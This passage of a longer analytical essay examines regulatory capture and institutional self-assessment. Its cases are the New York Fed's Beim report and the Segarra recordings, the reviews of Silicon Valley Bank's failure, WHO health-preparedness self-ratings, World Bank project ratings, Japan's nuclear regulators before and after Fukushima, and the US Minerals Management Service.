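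The New York Fed tried to keep the benefits of closeness to banks while limiting the dangers. In *Testimony on Improving Financial Institution Supervision*, Dudley (2014) said that examiners had to move to another bank after three to five years, and that teams now spent more time at headquarters. However, the reorganisation after the crisis also moved risk specialists into the banks, where they could learn more but faced the same pressures as resident examiners. Previously, resident examiners had called them in from outside when needed.

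### What became of the report

Beim delivered the report in late summer 2009. He left it in draft, partly to keep it secret and partly because he thought Dudley might want changes. Dudley thanked him and never contacted him about it again. In 2011 the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress had created to study the crisis, published the report among hundreds of documents. The commission had obtained them by subpoena, a power the Texas council lacks. The release surprised Beim and the New York Fed, but almost nobody else noticed.

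Dudley later told the Senate that many changes in supervision came directly from Beim's recommendations. The New York Fed moved some of its most senior people to front-line posts at the largest banks, hired more risk specialists, increased training, held regular town-hall meetings and funded ideas that supervisory staff voted for. It also made speaking up part of examiners' performance reviews, which assessed their "engagement with colleagues" and "willingness to share insights". Beim had wanted to reward examiners for being willing to contradict a manager, but an examiner could do well on both of these measures without disagreeing with anyone.

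Another change moved the most important decisions to a committee of 16 officials from across the Federal Reserve, three of them from the New York Fed. Dudley considered this a safeguard against capture because no person or regional Fed bank could decide alone. Beim disagreed because he thought supervisors already spent too much time vetting one another's ideas and needed more independent judgment. A committee can probably guard against one official who favours a bank, but it probably does little to correct an outlook that most of its members share.

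### Carmen Segarra at Goldman Sachs

Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who had spent more than 13 years helping banks comply with regulations, was one of the new specialists. She joined the New York Fed's team at Goldman Sachs on 31 October 2011. Seven months later the head of the team, Michael Silva, dismissed her. Silva was one of the eight officials who had helped Beim with his report.

Segarra was worried by what she was seeing, so she bought a small recorder and taped about 46 hours of meetings and conversations. ProPublica and *This American Life* published excerpts in September 2014, focusing on two disputes.

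The first concerned a deal between Goldman and Banco Santander, a large Spanish bank that needed to meet a new capital requirement. Goldman agreed to hold some of the shares in Santander's Brazilian subsidiary for a few years, which reduced the capital Santander needed. Silva put Goldman's fee at $40 million. He called the deal "legal but shady" and told his team he wanted to keep Goldman nervous. Segarra had found a clause that seemed to require the New York Fed's "no objection". When a Goldman executive said the clause was only for the firm's own benefit, the examiners did not pursue the matter. One of them worried afterwards that hard questions might discourage Goldman from disclosing such deals in future.

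Dudley defended this outcome at the Senate hearing. His lawyers had judged the deal legal, the parties had disclosed it publicly, and Spain's central bank had no objection. The New York Fed had also made Goldman tell Santander that the Fed had not approved the deal. When Senator Elizabeth Warren asked whether anyone had warned the European Banking Authority, whose capital requirement Santander was trying to meet, Dudley said he did not know.

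The second dispute led up to Segarra's dismissal. She had to determine whether Goldman had a firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest, as Federal Reserve guidance required. She concluded that it did not. One Goldman executive had told examiners that there was "no one policy per se", and another said the bank had no definition of a conflict of interest. In April 2012, according to Segarra and another examiner who was present, specialists from other banks' teams agreed that Goldman's policies fell short.

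In May a colleague pointed out that Goldman's published code of conduct had a section on conflicts. Silva then tried to persuade Segarra to say that Goldman had a policy but needed to improve it greatly. She refused to change her conclusion but offered to submit it and let her superiors overrule her. A week later he fired her, saying that the New York Fed had lost confidence in her ability not to substitute her judgment for everyone else's.

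The New York Fed said it dismissed Segarra entirely because of her performance and rejected her allegations about the integrity of its supervision. Dudley added that the decision-making committee, most of whose members came from outside New York, had also concluded that Goldman had a policy. Silva, in his account, had wanted her to look into whether the policy was good enough. Goldman said it had long taken a comprehensive approach to conflicts and pointed out that Segarra had applied unsuccessfully for jobs there. Two compliance experts whom ProPublica consulted, both former bank examiners, said the code of conduct would not qualify as the firm-wide policy the guidance described.

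Segarra sued, claiming that the New York Fed had retaliated against her for refusing to change a finding. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2014 because the facts did not fit the statute she relied on, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2015. Neither court decided why the New York Fed had fired her.

The recordings are better evidence of how the New York Fed handled disagreement than of whether Segarra was right about Goldman. Her manager, Johnathon Kim, praised her work but told her that colleagues found her too sharp. He advised her to say "definitely" only when there was a consensus. The recordings partly support his criticism, since she sometimes interrupted people and could be blunt. But in his report almost three years earlier, Beim had advised the New York Fed to accept difficult personalities for the sake of independent judgment, and had warned that building consensus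 weakened examiners' findings.

### Dudley and Beim before the Senate

The Senate subcommittee held its hearing on 21 November 2014. *Senate Democrats blast New York Fed over bank regulation* reports that only Democrats attended and that they criticized Dudley harshly. He agreed that regulators always had to guard against capture but denied that the recordings showed the New York Fed was failing. He said the broadcasters had released about ten minutes of the 46 hours of recordings and that he had been unable to listen to the rest.

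That is a fair objection to judging the whole institution by the excerpts. Dudley's main positive evidence was weaker. He said supervision should be judged by the strength of the banking system, and pointed out that the largest banks had more than doubled their core capital since 2009. Their greater strength mattered a great deal to the public, but new capital rules and compulsory stress tests helped produce it, and examiners could still be deferential at a bank with plenty of capital.

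In another of the senators' examples, a team of Federal Reserve experts recommended in 2009 a full examination of the JPMorgan Chase unit that later lost about $6 billion in the "London Whale" trades, but the New York Fed did not carry it out. Dudley said that his staff had been short of time and that another agency was mainly responsible for supervising the trading. Understaffing can look like deference from the outside, and this example does not show which of them explains the missed examination.

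Senator Jack Reed questioned how the New York Fed chose its president. Six of its directors made the choice, subject to approval by the Federal Reserve Board in Washington, and banks elected three of the six. Dudley replied that bankers on the board of directors took no part in the choice. Reed worried that staff might still believe their president owed his job partly to the banks, whatever his own views.

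Dudley said he had carried out "the vast majority" of Beim's recommendations, but no outsider had checked. Warren therefore proposed that Beim return, interview the staff again and publish his findings. Dudley said he would like to think about it and did not agree when she pressed him, while Beim said he would be delighted to return.

Beim did not doubt Dudley's good intentions. He told the senators that the New York Fed had made real changes but that they had "not gone far enough", though he admitted that he had not been back since 2009 and knew only what he had read in the press. He favored a law barring regulators from working for any bank for three years after they left. Silva had joined GE Capital in 2013, and Beim asked how the possibility of such a job could not have been in the back of Silva's mind. Norbert Michel of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, objected that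 a long ban would create a permanent bureaucracy with little incentive to do well. He wanted Congress to take bank regulation away from the Federal Reserve altogether.

Robert Hockett, a Cornell law professor who had worked at the New York Fed, gave the most mixed account. The New York Fed's general counsel had often mentioned the Beim report to him and had recruited him partly as a contrarian. Hockett had seen no capture himself, but he had never worked in bank examination, and friends elsewhere in the Federal Reserve had told him stories much like Segarra's. The general counsel had also talked of setting up a department for contrarian thinking, but this did not happen while Hockett was there, perhaps because the staff were too busy.

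The New York Fed therefore found deference in its own ranks, which a sceptic about self-assessment might not have expected. It had given an outsider free access and let him keep his wording. But finding the problem did not guarantee that the New York Fed would fix it, and the secrecy that encouraged employees to be candid also meant that no outsider could ask what it had done. Timing probably also helped the New York Fed find the problem, because Beim's first inquiry mainly covered supervision before Dudley became president. Dudley was much less willing to commission a second, which would have judged his own reforms in public.

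### Three accounts of Silicon Valley Bank's failure

Nobody carried out a second review to compare with Beim's. In 2023, however, reviewers inside and outside the Federal Reserve both examined the same supervisory failure, so their reports can be compared.

Silicon Valley Bank in California grew from about $50 billion in assets at the start of 2018 to about $210 billion at the end of 2022. It invested heavily in long-term, fixed-rate securities, which lost value when interest rates rose. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. They rushed to do so after the bank's parent company announced a $1.8 billion loss on 8 March 2023, and California regulators closed the bank two days later. The failure cost the federal deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco had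 supervised the bank, so the case is not a test of the reforms in New York.

Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, requested an internal review on 13 March. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) to the resulting report explains that the reviewers were employees who had not directly supervised the bank. They could read internal communications and interview staff, but had only about six weeks. The Federal Reserve published the report on 28 April, along with supervisory records that it normally keeps confidential.

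The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published its own account the same day. In September, the Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General (OIG) published its *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). Federal law requires such a review when a bank failure causes a large loss to the insurance fund.

| | Federal Reserve's own review | GAO | Inspector general |
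|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Staff from within the Federal Reserve | Separate agency that reports to Congress | Separate office, but the Federal Reserve Board's chair appoints its head |
| Published | April 2023 | April 2023 | September 2023 |
| Main criticism of supervisors | They underestimated the bank's weaknesses and did too little about those they found | They were too slow to take stronger action | They did not adapt as the bank grew, and paid too little attention to rising interest rates |

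The internal review criticized supervisors for failing to appreciate how vulnerable the bank was and for not making sure that managers fixed known problems quickly enough. News Sniffer's *Key Takeaways From Regulatory Review of Bank Failures*, an archived news report, notes that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. It also cites the GAO's finding that supervisors began preparing an enforcement action in August 2022 and had not finished when the bank collapsed. The insiders and the fully independent auditors largely agreed that supervisors had been slow.

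Barr (2023) told the Senate that an emphasis on consensus had been part of the problem. Beim had made the same criticism in New York 14 years earlier.

The reports differed more over who was to blame. The internal review partly blamed a less assertive approach to supervision under Barr's predecessor, Randal Quarles, and the Federal Reserve's response to a 2018 law that had relaxed requirements for all but the largest banks. Employees said they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before acting. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, by bankregblog, noted that these employees described a change in expectations that no formal policy had required, so an evaluator who read only official policies would have missed it. Even so, the review conceded that stricter requirements might not have saved the bank.

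The inspector general focused on decisions by supervisors and their managers. According to the law firm Davis Polk, which compared the two reports, the inspector general found that examiners spent fewer hours on the bank between 2018 and 2020 even as it grew rapidly, that some lacked experience with large, complex banks, and that in 2019 they missed weaknesses in how the bank planned for withdrawals. The inspector general connected the 2018 law to lighter supervision only for the period when the bank had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets, and did not blame a change of culture under Quarles.

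Quarles disputed the internal review too. He said he had urged supervisors to spend less time on routine administrative matters and concentrate on serious dangers such as interest-rate risk. Davis Polk points out that the public cannot check his account without a record of what he told supervisors.

Davis Polk argues that the inspector general was harder on the staff because of greater independence and more time. The firm represents banks, which have an interest in showing that lighter rules were not at fault. It overstates the contrast when it calls the first report essentially a self-assessment by the supervisory staff, since the people who wrote that report had not supervised the bank. The inspector general had about six months, and the extra time alone may explain some of the added detail. The Federal Reserve's head of supervision said that the inspector general's findings "reinforce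 the results of" the internal review, according to beSpacific.

The self-review was therefore about as severe as the outside accounts on what had gone wrong, but somewhat gentler on the staff in explaining why. Barr had taken charge of supervision only in July 2022, KQED reports, so much of the criticism concerned the period before he arrived, as it had for Dudley in 2009. He also had little to gain from playing down the failures, because the bank had collapsed publicly, the GAO was already investigating, and the law required an inspector general to review the same evidence. None of the three reviews was designed to test for capture, which would have been harder to establish than slow supervision.

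The inspector general's recommendations also got a more formal response than Beim's. The Federal Reserve Board agreed to them in writing and set out how it would act on them, and the inspector general committed to checking that it did. Davis Polk noted that the inspector general did not say whether the results of those checks would be public. Beim's report remained a draft. In 2023 the Federal Reserve acknowledged that two reviews it had conducted after the 2008 crisis had influenced supervision but had circulated mostly inside the institution and were "never formally completed", a description that fits Beim's report.

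## Countries' self-ratings of health preparedness compared with outside ratings

The reviews of Silicon Valley Bank's failure covered a single case. To measure how much public bodies overrate themselves, researchers need many bodies that have been scored both by themselves and by outsiders. Such ratings exist in public health. Under the International Health Regulations, a legally binding agreement among 196 states, governments annually rate their own capacity to handle outbreaks. At least 93 of them have also invited outside experts to rate it.

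### Two ways of scoring the same capacities

The World Health Organization (WHO) collects the self-ratings. From 2010 to 2017, governments filled in a questionnaire with 256 questions, which produced a percentage score for each capacity. In 2018 WHO replaced it with a shorter form covering 13 capacities, such as laboratory testing, disease surveillance and food safety. *Evaluating implementation of International Health Regulations core capacities* (Razavi, Collins and colleagues, 2021) explains that officials choose one of five levels for each of 24 indicators, and a country must meet a list of conditions to claim a level. The form's 2021 edition has 35 indicators.

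In Sierra Leone, officials agree on the scores at a two- to three-day workshop, according to *Improving global health security through implementation of the National Action Plan for Health Security in Sierra Leone*. The officials come from the human health, animal health and environment sectors and the Office of National Security, with support from WHO and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Small groups discuss the evidence for each score and then present their recommendations to the whole workshop. This is more careful than having one official fill in the scores, but the participants are still rating work their own agencies are responsible for.

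The outside rating, called a joint external evaluation, dates from 2016. After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, many review panels had concluded that the self-ratings were not necessarily accurate, according to *Is countries' transparency associated with gaps between countries' self and external evaluations* (Tsai and Turbat, 2020). A government has to request the evaluation. It first rates itself with the evaluators' tool, and then a team of experts led by WHO visits for a week, examines the evidence with local officials and publishes a report. The scores again run from 1 to 5. WHO recommends an evaluation every four or five years.

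The outside rating is less independent than an audit because the government decides whether the visit happens and the visitors start from the government's own scores. If those scores influence the visitors, the gap between the two ratings will understate how generous the self-ratings are.

### Comparing one country's scores

For a country that has completed both ratings in the same year, Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity*, multiply each level by 20 to get a score out of 100, then subtract the outside score from the self-score. If one indicator in the first tool corresponds to two in the other, they average the two.

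| Capacity | Self-rating | Outside rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-warning surveillance | Level 4 (80) | Level 3 (60) | +20 |
| Emergency response | Level 4 (80) | Levels 3 and 2 on two indicators (50) | +30 |
| Laboratory testing | Level 3 (60) | Level 3 (60) | 0 |
| Risk communication | Level 3 (60) | Level 4 (80) | −20 |

The average difference is only 7.5 points, a little over a third of a level, but the officials and the visitors disagreed seriously about emergency response. Perhaps the officials relied on a written plan, while the visitors asked whether anyone had rehearsed it. Bishowkarma and colleagues suspect that disagreements often arise this way, because self-assessors may be satisfied that a capacity exists, while outsiders want to know whether it works.

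Self-ratings and outside ratings can also differ because the rating tools differ. The researchers matched indicators that measured the same concept, even if they were worded differently, and did not check whether both tools defined each level the same way. Two honest raters who agreed on every fact could therefore give different scores.

### A gap that shrank

Tsai and Katz (2018) made the first comparison in *Measuring Global Health Security*, using self-ratings and outside ratings from the same year for 32 countries. The outside ratings were consistently 1 to 1.5 points lower than the self-ratings on the five-point scale.

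*Improvement in annual reporting of self-assessments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (Kandel, Chungong and Mahjour, 2019) found much the same for 2017. Countries gave themselves 75% on average, and the outside experts gave them 56%. The self-scores were higher for all 13 capacities, by 9 points for controls at ports, airports and land crossings and by 30 for emergency response. But for 2018, the first year of the new form, the averages were almost identical, at 53.2% and 52.6%. Self-scores that year were 6 points higher than the experts' scores on preparedness and 5 points lower on diseases that spread from animals.

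The correlation between the two sets of scores also improved in 2018, from 0.59 to 0.87. A correlation of 1 would mean that one score perfectly predicted the other, but the two could still differ. If every government rated itself 20 points above the visitors' score, the correlation would be 1 and every self-rating would still be a level too high, so both figures are needed.

Stone, Weg and colleagues (2022) found less agreement in *Lack of Alignment Between WHO Joint External Evaluation and State Party Self-Assessment*. They looked at scores from 2018 and 2019 to see whether the US Department of Defense could use them to plan its work with partner countries. They tried three ways of matching the scales and concluded that the two systems did not align, partly because the tools defined many capacities differently.

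Bishowkarma and colleagues have since made the largest comparison, with 1,445 matched scores from 108 pairs of assessments in 93 countries. Both assessments in each pair came from the same calendar year. Over the whole period, self-scores were 13 points higher than outside scores, about two-thirds of a level, but the gap shrank with each major revision of the assessment tools.

| Period | Pairs of assessments | Average excess of self-scores (out of 100) |
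|---|---|---|
| January 2016 to January 2018 | 52 | 20 |
| February 2018 to December 2020 | 31 | 8 |
| January 2021 to June 2022 | 3 | Too few to judge |
| July 2022 to December 2023 | 22 | 6 |

Countries' scores and visitors' scores agreed almost perfectly in 2018 and have diverged since, but most of the original gap has closed. Across all the years, countries scored themselves more than 20 points higher than the visitors did on early-warning surveillance, emergency response, and programmes to prevent infections in hospitals. In the latest period, the difference was statistically significant for only three of 28 indicators, two of which concerned infection control. With 22 pairs of scores, however, a moderate gap on a single indicator could easily go undetected.

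Kandel, Bishowkarma and their co-authors all work for WHO, which designed both tools and would like them to agree, so their studies are partly self-assessments too. Still, they reported the early gap plainly, and their figure is close to the one Tsai and Katz had found.

### Why the ratings converged

Kandel and colleagues partly credit the new form. Officials answered hundreds of questions on the old form, but on the new one they pick a single level with specific conditions attached. Listing what level 4 requires makes that level harder to claim.

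The clearer questionnaire cannot fully explain the drop in self-scores, because they had begun to fall before it was introduced. Tsai and Turbat found that governments rated themselves lower on every item in 2017 than in 2016, while the old questionnaire was still in use. They suggest that governments had learned the visiting experts' standards, or scored themselves more cautiously because experts might come and check. Loss of funding could also have reduced some countries' real capacity. Because the visits began shortly before the questionnaire changed, these data cannot separate the effect of being checked from the effect of clearer questions.

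Tsai and Turbat also tested whether governments were deliberately inflating their scores. They expected larger gaps in countries with fewer civil liberties, where the press and public have less chance to contradict an official score. Instead, highly developed countries had about three times the odds of a larger-than-average gap. The researchers think experts in those countries interpreted the standards differently, and that poor countries had less room for disagreement because both scores were low. But they also found that some less free countries kept giving themselves 100 on more than 80% of the items, despite low development and few health workers. The pattern for richer countries is less clear in data covering a longer period, in which Bishowkarma and colleagues found a gap of about 11 points in both high-income and low-income countries and 17 points in lower-middle-income countries.

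There is no perfect measure of preparedness to judge either rating against. An outside team's scores depend on who is on the team, and a week is a short time to inspect a country's health system. Neither tool's scores were clearly associated with how well countries came through COVID-19. The gap between the ratings therefore measures disagreement, and some of it may reflect the outside teams' mistakes.

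### From competence to capture

Governments rated their competence in these exercises, and nobody asked them whether an industry had influenced them. Outsiders can verify much of what a health ministry says about itself, such as whether a laboratory can test for cholera. Capture is harder to verify, and officials may not notice cultural capture in themselves. That is a reason to expect self-ratings of capture to be less reliable than self-ratings of preparedness, though the health data cannot show by how much.

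The countries with both scores are also self-selected. Governments that invite inspectors may be more candid than others, or more in need of donors' money. Few high-income countries have taken part, and only two of the 108 pairs of scores came from the Americas. Timing is less of a problem in the best studies, which use pairs from the same year. Tsai and Turbat compared self-ratings from 2016 and 2017 with all the outside reports published by late 2018, so real changes in capacity may explain some of the gap they found.

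Even so, the early results give reason to distrust self-assessment in general. Officials with no industry to please rated themselves about a full level higher than outsiders did, even on a form with hundreds of specific questions. Chapter 554 does not provide the Texas council with a form or an outside rater. Employees criticized their own institution more harshly in the confidential interviews for the Beim report, but they were not grading it publicly.

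### World Bank staff and the firms they pay

The World Bank's ratings of its own projects are more relevant to the question of industry influence. When a project ends, the employee in charge writes a completion report and rates the outcome on a six-step scale, from highly unsatisfactory to highly satisfactory. The Bank's Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) then reviews the rating. The IEG completed 307 of these reviews in the 2025 fiscal year.

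*Corporate Influence in World Bank Lending* (Malik and Stone, 2018) reports that the Bank's Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) disagrees with World Bank staff's ratings in about 20% of cases, and usually lowers the rating when it does. Agreement in the other 80% is weaker evidence of honesty than it seems, because a standard review relies on the project's documents and an interview with the employee who led it, and so may miss whatever the staff left out. IEG does its own fieldwork for only a minority of projects.

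Malik and Stone studied whether large companies were linked to inflated ratings. Their assistants read 4,206 project reports and scored each objective from 0 to 4 according to how far the project had achieved it. For example, one project aimed to raise primary school enrolment in Calcutta from 25% to 30%. It reached 29%, four-fifths of the intended increase, and scored 3. Malik and Stone averaged each project's scores and compared the average with the staff's rating. They counted a rating as inflated if it was higher than the project's achievements would predict.

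Ratings were more inflated where one of the world's 500 largest companies held a contract to manage the project. Malik and Stone attribute this to the incentives of contractors and Bank staff. The Bank can withhold part of a loan when a project falls short, which may leave contractors unpaid, so they have a reason to lobby for full payment. Staff need a good rating to justify that payment, and good ratings also help their careers. The pattern held for Japanese companies and, less certainly, for American ones, but not for French, German or British ones. Japan and the United States have the most influence in the Bank, which supports a political explanation. Projects managed by the large companies achieved slightly less than others, so better results do not explain the higher ratings.

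This is the closest thing in these data to a measurement of capture in self-assessment, but it has weaknesses. Only about 2% of the projects had such a management contract. When Malik and Stone looked at all large contractors and controlled for both country and year, the effect on ratings was no longer statistically significant. They inferred the lobbying from the pattern rather than observing it, so the finding does not meet Carpenter's requirement to show industry action. Their measure of achievement also came from reports the staff had written, so the comparison would not reveal exaggeration if staff inflated the details as much as the final rating.

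World Bank IEG also studied the incentives behind these reports, drawing on interviews with 110 managers and staff of the Bank and its sister institutions. It found that an excessive focus on ratings encouraged people to treat self-evaluation as compliance, at the expense of candour. Precise scoring seems to have helped in the health data, but when a score affects someone's career, that person also has a reason to aim for a good score rather than an accurate one.

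Pressure may influence the reviewers too. In *Strategic Evaluations*, Qian, Vreeland and Zhao (2025) found that World Bank staff gave higher ratings to projects in the founding countries of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, a competitor led by China, after it opened in 2016. IEG also became less likely to lower those ratings. Qian and colleagues think the World Bank was trying to keep these borrowers. One of the three economists they interviewed said IEG staff might not want to look like an obstacle to lending, while another doubted that politics affected the ratings. IEG reports to the World Bank's board, not to the managers whose projects it reviews, but the Bank pays IEG's staff, and the board answers to member governments, including the borrowers.

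## Regulators that also promote: Japanese nuclear power and US offshore oil

World Bank employees rate projects whose success helps their own careers. Regulators face a similar problem when they, or the ministry above them, also have to promote the industry, because strict oversight can set it back. In both Japanese nuclear power and US offshore oil, the government separated the two roles only after a disaster.

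### A nuclear regulator inside the industry ministry

In 2001, Japan created the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) inside the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which also promoted nuclear power. METI did so partly through its energy agency, to which NISA formally belonged. NISA itself had no promotional duties, so the dual mandate to regulate and promote was the ministry's. But the minister signed every reactor licence. The law required the minister to put safety first if it conflicted with promotion, but left the minister to judge whether a conflict existed.

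The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) describes two kinds of NISA staff. "Policy makers" had joined METI after university and expected to work in several of its departments. "Experts" came in mid-career, mostly from private companies, including reactor manufacturers and operators, and usually stayed. Under a general government rule, officials changed jobs every two or three years. NISA tried to keep its policy makers for at least three years, but they might then move to another part of METI and perhaps return later.

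An official who delayed a reactor could therefore end up working for someone who wanted it built. The experts faced less of this problem, and NISA needed their knowledge, but they had gained it at the companies they now regulated. These arrangements don't prove capture, but they make cultural capture and information capture more likely.

Two other bodies shared NISA's work. A support organisation with about 460 employees carried out many of the inspections, while NISA itself had about 350 people working on nuclear safety. The Nuclear Safety Commission, an advisory body in the Cabinet Office, rechecked NISA's licensing reviews. According to the 2007 report, the bodies involved in licensing had always reached a consensus. That could mean that NISA did its reviews well, or that the Commission's reviewers thought the same way as NISA's.

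Japanese law also did not require operators to prepare for accidents more severe than those their plants were designed to withstand. Regulators considered the existing preventive measures adequate and asked operators to take further steps voluntarily.

### The 2007 peer review

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets international nuclear safety standards, reviewed NISA at Japan's request. NISA first answered a questionnaire and wrote a self-assessment. In February 2007 a small team checked whether the self-assessment was consistent and complete, and chose the issues for the main visit. In June, ten experts from nine countries and IAEA staff spent six days in Japan. They interviewed officials, watched an inspection at a power plant and compared what they learned with IAEA standards. The IAEA called the service "neither an inspection nor an audit" and described it as a way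 for regulators to learn from one another.

The reviewers praised Japan for updating its nuclear safety laws after incidents, and NISA for its recruitment and training. Some of their recommendations touched on the problems that investigators later emphasised.

| Subject | The reviewers' opinion | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | NISA was "effectively independent" of METI's energy agency | Laws that made this clearer |
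| Division of work | Responsibilities seemed "intertwined" | Clearer roles for NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission, especially in writing safety guides |
| Staff rotation | It could weaken expertise and continuity | Different rotation patterns, particularly for senior managers |
| Relations with industry | NISA's programme for managing them was an example of best practice | Relations that were frank and open, yet formal |

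The reviewers assessed NISA's independence too narrowly. IAEA standards required a regulator to be independent of any body that promoted nuclear technology. The reviewers noted that METI itself promoted it, but their conclusion about independence covered only METI's energy agency. They also treated staff rotation as a threat to NISA's expertise and did not discuss how it might affect an official's willingness to displease METI.

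The reviewers had the impression that NISA overruled operators instead of listening to them, and that it made many detailed decisions itself. A regulator that is overbearing about details can still be lenient on expensive questions such as tsunami defences. The reviewers also found that NISA had no formal system for employees to raise concerns or settle internal disputes, so an employee who thought it was too lenient would have had few safe ways to say so.

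The review seems to have had little effect. The Atomic Energy Society of Japan complained that the review's scope had been limited and that the government had not applied for the follow-up visit. Years later, a Japanese regulator said that the 2007 team had also pointed out a weakness in inspections and that Japan had never acted on it. The IAEA could recommend changes but could not require Japan to adopt them or to invite the reviewers back.

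### The parliamentary commission's finding of capture

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. Within three months, IAEA experts were stressing the need for independent regulators (Tanaka, 2011). The Japan Times (2011) reported that the governing party also wanted to take the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) out of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI).

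Parliament appointed its own ten-member commission, which included scientists, doctors, lawyers and a local resident. The commission's executive summary was published in English as *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan). The commission held 900 hours of hearings and made nine trips to nuclear plants, according to Nuclear Engineering International. In July 2012 it concluded that the relationship between NISA and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), amounted to regulatory capture. It explained the term as a situation in which "the oversight of the industry by regulators effectively ceases" (quoted in World Socialist Web Site, 2012).

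The commission cited specific decisions to support this conclusion. NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. NISA knew TEPCO had not dealt with the danger but did not order it to. The Nuclear Safety Commission told operators they did not need to plan for a long power failure, then asked them to write the justification. After the attacks of September 2001, US regulators required plants to prepare for losing large parts of a site. NISA learned of this requirement but did not pass it on to Japanese operators. The utilities' lobby group also resisted stricter rules on severe accidents and earthquakes.

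This evidence comes closer to meeting Carpenter's test than Beim's evidence from New York. The known tsunami risk and the US requirement give a benchmark for the public interest, and the lobbying shows industry action. Causation is less certain, because NISA might have made some of the same mistakes through overconfidence alone. The World Nuclear News article *Fukushima a disaster 'Made in Japan'* reports that the commission found fault with everyone involved and blamed Japanese culture rather than any single organisation. If culture was the main cause, moving the regulator to another ministry would not have been enough.

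Both the IAEA team and the commission were outsiders, but they worked differently. The IAEA team started from NISA's account of itself and compared it with a list of standards. The commission reconstructed particular decisions and asked who had influenced them. It also knew from the accident which decisions had mattered most.

### A separate authority with a rule against returning

In September 2012, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission. It is attached to the environment ministry but makes its own decisions. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners with parliament's consent, and employees of nuclear operators cannot serve.

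Most of the NRA's first staff came from NISA, so creating a new agency might have changed little. Parliament therefore added a rule that NRA staff could not transfer to government bodies that promote nuclear power, with exceptions during the first five years. This removed one reason for NRA officials to please METI. It did not stop METI officials from joining the NRA, and in 2022 one of them became head of its staff. In 2014 the NRA absorbed the support organisation, which gave it more technical experts of its own.

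The commissioners hold most of their meetings in public and stream them online, and the NRA publishes notes of its staff's meetings with utilities. An outsider can therefore compare what a utility asked for with what the commissioners decided, which was much harder under NISA.

An IAEA team of 19 experts from 17 countries and five IAEA staff returned in January 2016. They spent 12 days in Japan and concluded that the NRA was independent and transparent but needed more technical competence, Nuclear Engineering International reports. Japan asked for a follow-up visit in 2020, which it had not done after the 2007 review. The follow-up team found "considerable headway", according to the IAEA. An IAEA team had also called NISA effectively independent, so the praise for the NRA's independence needs some support from other evidence.

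### Refusals, delays and new pressure

The NRA's decisions provide that support. In 2013 it made measures against severe accidents compulsory and applied the new standards to existing plants. Japan had 54 reactors before the accident, and only 14 had restarted by the end of 2024. Utilities spent trillions of yen on upgrades and closed some older reactors rather than upgrade them. Court rulings and opposition from local governments caused some of the delay, so the NRA's strictness does not account for all the idle reactors.

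Individual cases are clearer. In 2020 Kyushu Electric had to shut down a reactor at Sendai because it had missed a deadline for building anti-terrorism facilities and the NRA refused to extend the deadline. In 2021 the NRA barred TEPCO from operating its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant because of security failures, and it kept the ban in place until the end of 2023. In November 2024 it rejected Tsuruga 2, the first reactor it had rejected under the 2013 standards, because the operator could not rule out an active fault beneath it. During that review NRA staff discovered that the operator had rewritten geological data. The NRA still depended on the operator for much of its information, but it checked that information and was prepared to refuse approval.

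NISA would probably not have made these decisions, but separation from METI does not fully explain them. The accident had also made leniency politically dangerous, and parliament had changed the law, the staffing rules and the openness of meetings at the same time.

Pressure on the NRA grew as memories of the accident faded and energy prices rose. In 2023 the government moved the limit on reactors' working lives out of the nuclear safety law and into a law that METI administers. It also let operators exclude some shutdown time from the limit, so that reactors could run beyond 60 years. The five commissioners approved the related safety rules by four votes to one. Akira Ishiwatari, a geologist, voted against them because he saw no safety reason for the change, and another commissioner complained about the rush. NRA staff had discussed the plan privately with METI officials in 2022, before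 the commissioners took it up. The NRA keeps its main power, since it still inspects ageing reactors and can refuse to let them run. But the private talks show that a regulator can still work closely with a ministry after being separated from it.

### Oil leases, royalties and safety in one US agency

The US government, by contrast, created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) partly to solve problems that separation had caused. Christopher Carrigan tells its history in his Harvard dissertation, *Structured to Fail?* (2012). Before 1982, one agency in the Interior Department sold offshore leases, while another supervised drilling and collected royalties, the government's share of companies' oil revenue. The two agencies duplicated some work, neglected other work and fought over jurisdiction. Oil thefts and poor accounting cost the government several hundred million dollars a year.

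Interior Secretary James Watt gave the Minerals Management Service (MMS) three jobs: leasing the seabed, regulating the safety of drilling there, and collecting oil and gas revenue from federal land and waters. Critics later argued that the combination gave the MMS too much reason to favour production. More leases and drilling brought in more revenue, and strict safety inspections could slow both.

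In 2008, the Interior Department's inspector general reported that nearly a third of the staff in one MMS programme had accepted gifts or hospitality from oil companies. The programme took oil instead of cash from companies and then sold it. In 2010, the inspector general reported that employees at an office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, that oversaw drilling had accepted lunches, tickets to sporting events, and hunting and fishing trips from oil companies. One employee said that almost all the inspectors had worked for oil companies and had grown up in the same towns as the people they inspected.

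Most of this evidence shows conflicts of interest and close social ties rather than changed decisions. A more specific allegation is that a supervisor accepted trips from a drilling company and then wrote a letter supporting its $90 million insurance claim. The Lake Charles gifts had largely stopped by 2007, after that case came to light. The acting inspector general, Mary Kendall, described the former industry employees she had met at the MMS as highly professional and passionate about their work.

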